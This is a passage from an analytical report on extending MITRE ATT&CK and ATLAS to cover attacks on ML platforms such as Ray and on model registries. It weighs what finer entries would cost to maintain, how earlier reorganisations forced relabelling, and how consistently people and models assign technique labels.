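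Both reasons count against adding an ML platform to ATT&CK. Ray, MLflow and Triton usually run on Linux or in containers, and most of the detailed evidence concerns Ray. The Containers platform is a partial counterexample, since containers also depend on an underlying operating system. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense quickly found more than enough public evidence to justify a set of container techniques, and its *ATT&CK for Containers* describes a single platform covering both Docker and Kubernetes. ML workflows have one well-documented behaviour that ATT&CK lacks, which is too little to justify a platform.

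Adding an analytic under an existing technique would be the quickest improvement. For T1190, it could read, "A service that runs users' code accepts a job from an account or address not seen in the past 30 days, and the job then contacts a new external host." This analytic would have helped the company with the contractors. But an analytic belongs to one technique, so an analyst who filed the same attack under T1133 would not find it.

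Analytics are also the best way to cover checkpoint theft. In version 18, MITRE introduced a detection strategy for bulk or unusual access to private code repositories. It could write a similar one for model registries and add advice on checkpoints to the techniques for cloud storage and network drives. MITRE says it uses many contributions to strengthen existing entries, and its rule against laboratory demonstrations covers new behaviour. It may therefore accept better advice on detecting a familiar kind of theft, even without a documented theft of a model.

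Until someone reports a real case of tampering with a registered model, an ATLAS entry linked to ATT&CK looks like the best choice, because ATLAS accepts attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Strom and colleagues recognised that where evidence of real attacks was scarce, people could use ATT&CK's methods to build a separate catalogue, which might include theoretical behaviour. MITRE could widen ATLAS's Container Registry entry to cover model registries and link it to T1565.001 and T1080. But ATLAS has no detection strategies, so advice on registry logs would still have to go in ATT&CK.

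Software developers can publish their own guidance on ATT&CK techniques without waiting for MITRE. AWS's *Cloud Administration Command* reproduces MITRE's description of the technique and adds a section on how it applies to Amazon's cloud. Anyscale could publish a similar page for Ray users on T1190 or T1133, listing the exact job records to collect and the setting that turns on authentication, and update it with each release. Analysts would still have no common label for attacks on different schedulers, because a vendor's page cannot add techniques to ATT&CK.

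## What would finer entries cost to maintain?

Three new entries would be a small addition to a catalogue as large as ATT&CK, but MITRE would have to keep them up to date, and so would everyone who uses ATT&CK's labels in detection rules, incident reports and lists of controls. Nobody appears to have published how much staff time an entry takes, so this section compares the work involved.

### How fast the two catalogues are growing

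| Catalogue and date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise ATT&CK, October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 |
| Enterprise ATT&CK, October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 |
| Enterprise ATT&CK, April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| Enterprise ATT&CK, October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 |
| ATLAS, November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| ATLAS, July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 178 |

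Enterprise ATT&CK grew by about 8 percent in two years, while ATLAS grew by 59 percent in ten months. The November figures for ATLAS come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites the catalogue's changelog. MITRE lists ATLAS updates in 18 months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about four a year. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases.

The totals understate how much ATT&CK changes. It had 475 sub-techniques in both October 2025 and April 2026, although MITRE withdrew some and added others in between.

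### What goes into an entry

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* reproduces the text that MITRE added in version 19. One new entry, on attackers who hide malicious content with invisible Unicode characters, has seven references and mentions three other techniques. If MITRE redefines any of those techniques, someone has to check this entry too.

An entry's detection guidance depends on data components, which are ATT&CK's names for kinds of log record. All three drafts above rely on Application Log Content for the records kept by Ray, MLflow or a model server. MITRE moved that component from version 1.1 to 2.0 in October 2025, to 3.0 in April 2026, and to 3.1 in October.

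Other organisations then have to connect the entry to their own material. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), researchers needed to match 82 techniques with controls for software supply chains, but existing mappings covered only 44. For the other 38, they filtered the candidate matches, and two researchers reviewed the remaining candidates. They disagreed 26 times, and a third researcher settled those cases.

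Upkeep is a recognised concern at MITRE. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support ATT&CK's long-term sustainability.

### Relabelling after the 2020 reorganisation

ATT&CK had no sub-techniques until 2020. MITRE (2020) released a test version with them in March and the final version in July, replacing 266 techniques with 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. The list of top-level techniques became much shorter, but the total number of labels rose by 61 percent.

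The change made PowerShell, formerly T1086, a sub-technique of Command and Scripting Interpreter, with the new identifier T1059.001. MITRE merged two techniques for creating and modifying Windows services into one sub-technique. It dropped Commonly Used Port because most harmless network traffic fit its description. It also split a technique covering two related Windows features and moved its procedure examples to the new entries.

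This reorganisation produced some labels that are useful for describing ML attacks. Two of the ten labels on the first ShadowRay campaign, "Python" and "/etc/passwd and /etc/shadow", date from it. Before then, an analyst could have recorded that the attackers stole credentials, but had no separate label for reading the Linux password files.

A split like that one is not very disruptive, because a report with the parent label is still correct, only less specific. But people may never add the finer label. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied the public Sigma rules maintained by the SigmaHQ project. Of 3,110 rules in spring 2026, 1,058 (34 percent) were labeled only with parent techniques even though sub-techniques existed. Some of those rules may be that broad, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that rules written before sub-techniques were introduced got them late,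 if at all. Another 348 rules had no technique label.

### The 2026 split of Defense Evasion

In April 2026 MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic in two. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, techniques for avoiding detection now belong to a tactic called Stealth, and techniques for breaking defences belong to one called Defense Impairment. A smaller number of techniques moved to other tactics.

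MITRE merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and reissued the remaining sub-techniques under new identifiers. MITRE had created T1562 only in 2020, so someone who adopted it then had to relabel the same rules again within six years. Virkud and colleagues, whose study of labelling appears below, found that T1562 was among the ten techniques with the most rules across three commercial products in 2022.

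Elastic updated the labels on its own rules automatically, but customers have to relabel the rules they wrote themselves. Replacing T1562 with T1685 is simple, but for other rules someone must decide whether the behaviour avoids a defence or disables it.

Old alerts are harder to deal with because each one keeps the label it had when it was raised. TA0005, which used to identify Defense Evasion, now identifies Stealth. If one of a company's rules detected an attacker turning off antivirus software in March 2026, and another detected a disguised miner in June, a search for TA0005 would find both alerts, although only the June one concerns Stealth. Elastic also stores the tactic's name with each alert, so an analyst can still separate them, but a chart based on the identifier would mix the two.

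Central maintenance makes the work much faster. SigmaHQ relabelled its whole collection in a single commit on 29 April 2026, one day after MITRE released version 19. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that no process checks whether Sigma labels match what the rules detect. One rule looks for failed attempts to open the Windows database of services but is labelled as discovering application windows. A bulk update would preserve such a mistake.

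ATT&CK Sync, a website from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists what changed between two versions of ATT&CK. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a related tool, the Mappings Editor, for people who link controls to techniques. A user loads an existing set of links, and the editor flags any whose technique has a new identifier, name, description or list of mitigations. The user still has to judge whether each link is correct.

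Adding a technique for job submission would not cause a migration like these. Existing T1190 labels would stay valid, and analysts would only need to add the new label to past cases they wanted to count. The larger risk is that MITRE might later combine job submission with its entries for cloud and ESXi commands. Combining them would be sensible, but everyone who had used the separate labels would have to change them.

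### How often people and models agree on a label

Finer entries could also take more work to maintain if analysts choose differently among them. Several studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labelled sentences in summaries of 83 incidents. They used only parent techniques, yet their average kappa was 0.68, and 49 of the 114 techniques measured fell below the researchers' target of 0.7. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.76. Its annotators received worked examples for training and written guidance on the cases that most often caused disagreement.

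In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers had the easier task of checking existing labels, including sub-techniques. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.67. The three studies used different reports and procedures, so we can't tell from their scores whether sub-techniques reduce agreement.

Labels on commercial detection rules agree far less. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as of October 2022. They found 37 threats, such as particular malware or vulnerabilities, that were each named in rules from at least two of the products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique, and the products agreed completely on only one.

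Part of the difference is legitimate, since two rules about the same malware may detect different behaviors. But Virkud and colleagues also found nearly identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for unusual use of `nslookup`, a tool for looking up domain names. Elastic classified it as command and control, in which attackers communicate with a compromised machine, while Splunk classified it as exfiltration. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the attacker's goal depending on which product raised the alert.

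Virkud and colleagues considered only parent techniques, so sub-techniques cannot explain the disagreement. Keeping entries broad does not make labelling consistent when their definitions overlap, as those of T1190 and T1133 do for an open Ray cluster.

The best evidence on granularity comes from language models. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) ran 347 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team and recorded the programs each test started. Models then ranked up to five possible labels for each test.

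| Model | Correct technique in top five | Correct sub-technique in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.91% | 74.76% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the best model run locally | 66.57% | 46.26% |

The sub-technique scores cover only the 214 tests that had a sub-technique as the correct answer, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. Still, the stronger model lost less accuracy on the finer labels, about 16 percentage points against 20, which suggests that this loss will shrink as models improve. Giving the local models the official list of names and identifiers also raised their sub-technique scores by an average of 7.7 points.

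Across the local models, the average score on attacks that failed partway was about 4 points lower for techniques and 11 points lower for sub-techniques. This matters for Ray, where attackers' jobs sometimes crash before they do anything recognisable.

Models also tend to confuse sub-techniques that share a parent. *TechniqueRAG* (2025) gives those under Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) as a common example. That is a reason not to put job submission there, where models would have to choose between it and Python, Unix Shell, Cloud API and Container CLI/API for the same incident.

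Some apparent errors come from the scoring. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines a benchmark that gives no credit for a sub-technique when the answer key lists only the parent technique. The paper instead uses other language models to judge whether each label matches the key. Each judge gave the same verdict in all three trials for 89 to 93 percent of labels.

### Entries that age with a product

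In October 2024, MITRE replaced the product names Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace in ATT&CK's list of platforms with the broader terms Identity Provider and Office Suite. It made the change to better reflect what attackers actually do. Microsoft had renamed Azure AD as Entra ID the year before, so that name was already out of date.

ATLAS has had a similar problem. Its entry AI Agent Tool Invocation, which fits the misuse of an exposed AI assistant, used to be called LLM Plugin Compromise. "Plugin" was the usual word for a language model's add-on tools in 2023, but soon became too narrow. The behaviour the entry described was general enough for MITRE to keep the entry and change its name.

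### Twenty-four techniques or three

Suppose MITRE wants to cover eight ML products. In each one, an attacker can submit a job, replace a stored model or copy a checkpoint. MITRE could write a technique for every combination of product and action, 24 in all. Or it could write three techniques, one for each action, and give each eight analytics, one for each product.

Both designs need 24 analytics, because the products produce different logs. The first also needs 24 definitions, 24 detection strategies and 24 lists of mitigations, while the second needs three of each. Enterprise ATT&CK gained a net 24 techniques in the two years to October 2026, so the first design would double that growth to cover eight products.

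Suppose product C changes its API. Users send jobs to a new web address, and the log field containing the command has a new name. Detection rules that search for the old address will find nothing, possibly without an error message. Under either design, someone has to rewrite the analytic for jobs on C, and companies have to update their own rules. The only extra work with 24 techniques is to check whether the definition of "Submit Job to Product C" mentions the old address.

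The designs differ more if the new API changes what users can do. If C dropped its separate function for replacing models and made users submit a job instead, "Submit Job to Product C" and "Replace Model in Product C" would cover the same request. MITRE might merge them and revoke one, and analysts would have to relabel old cases, as they did with T1562. With three behavioural techniques, MITRE would rewrite two analytics and leave the labels unchanged. A case in which an attacker used a job to replace a model would get both labels.

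| Event or task | 24 product techniques | 3 behavioural techniques with 24 analytics |
|---|---|---|
| C moves its job function | Rewrite one analytic and check one definition | Rewrite one analytic |
| C's maker discontinues it | Deprecate three techniques | Remove three analytics |
| Attackers reach a ninth product | No label until MITRE writes one | The label exists, but the product has no analytic |
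| Counting malicious jobs on all products | Search eight labels | Search one label |
| Counting all attacks on C | Search three labels | Search three labels and read the cases |

Product techniques make it easier to count attacks on one product. Analysts would also rarely disagree about which product an attacker used, except when one product runs on top of another, as Ray can on Kubernetes.

The behavioural design puts product-specific detail in a part of the entry that MITRE can replace without changing anyone's labels, but someone still has to maintain that detail. Analytics for one product would need updating more often than those for a platform such as Linux. ATT&CK is updated only twice a year, so some analytics for a fast-changing product such as Ray would be out of date between updates unless the product's developers helped to maintain them.

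### The case for keeping entries broad

Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued at MITRE's ATT&CK conference in October 2025 that attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years. According to the summary in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), he thinks new technologies, gaps in what defenders can see and a fascination with novelty create an illusion of change. A company should therefore concentrate on the techniques that past attackers used most.

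The ShadowRay campaigns partly support this view, because most of what the attackers did after getting in was familiar from attacks on other Linux servers. A company that detected such activity well might have found the miners without knowing anything about Ray. Time spent on a rare ML technique could also leave less time for a common one.

However, counts of techniques depend on the labels available, and broad labels make attackers' behaviour look more stable than it is. If ten groups submit malicious jobs to Ray clusters and analysts label every case T1190 and Python, the statistics will show attackers using familiar techniques. The counts also omit cases that defenders cannot see, and few companies may be watching Ray's job records.

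Frequency is also a poor guide when a rare attack could do great damage. Suppose a company expects one mining attack a year, costing $50,000, and one theft of its most valuable model every 100 years, costing $100 million. The average annual loss is $50,000 from mining and $1 million from theft, yet a list ranked by frequency would put mining first. But nobody knows the real frequency of model theft, so a company could justify almost any priority by assuming a different frequency.

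Even a large expected loss is mainly a reason to protect the model. The company can limit access to its checkpoints whether or not ATT&CK has a technique for stealing them. The argument for a new technique is stronger when the label itself helps defenders. At the same conference, Stef Rand, also of Red Canary, described how a label helped Red Canary track attacks that trick people into copying and running malicious commands. MITRE gave that behaviour its own sub-technique about a year after the first report.

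Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group proposed keeping more detail at the level of procedures, which defenders would describe in a common format and store in a searchable library. This would suit checkpoint theft well, because an analyst could keep the existing collection technique and record "model weights" in a separate field. A manager could then count the cases without a new technique. The scheme would work across companies only if they all used the same format.

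### Adding entries locally

A company that needs a finer label right away can add one to its own copy of ATT&CK. ATT&CK Workbench, free software from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lets organisations edit the catalogue and create their own entries. At the 2025 conference, Jared Quinn of the FBI showed how to use it for malicious medical-image files. Quinn wrote a healthcare sub-technique under User Execution (T1204), with its own mitigations, detections and analytics.

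The bank with the fraud model could do the same for replacing a registered model. It would not have to wait for a real case, because MITRE's evidence rules apply only to the public catalogue. The entry could name the bank's own registry, logs and approval process, which would make it much more useful to staff than a general one.

Outsiders would not know what the label meant. If another bank called the same behaviour "Model Registry Poisoning", neither bank could find it in the other's reports by searching for its own label, and an outside investigator would have to learn both names. Security products may not accept the label. Elastic's customers can choose only techniques from version 19 of ATT&CK in the menu when they write a rule, so the bank would have to record its label somewhere else.

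The bank would also have to maintain its own entries. A company with its own sub-technique under T1562 would have found in April 2026 that the parent no longer existed, and would have had to choose a new one. Labeling each incident with both the closest public entry and the local one avoids most of the confusion. The bank could use Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) in anything it shares and keep the finer label for its own searches.
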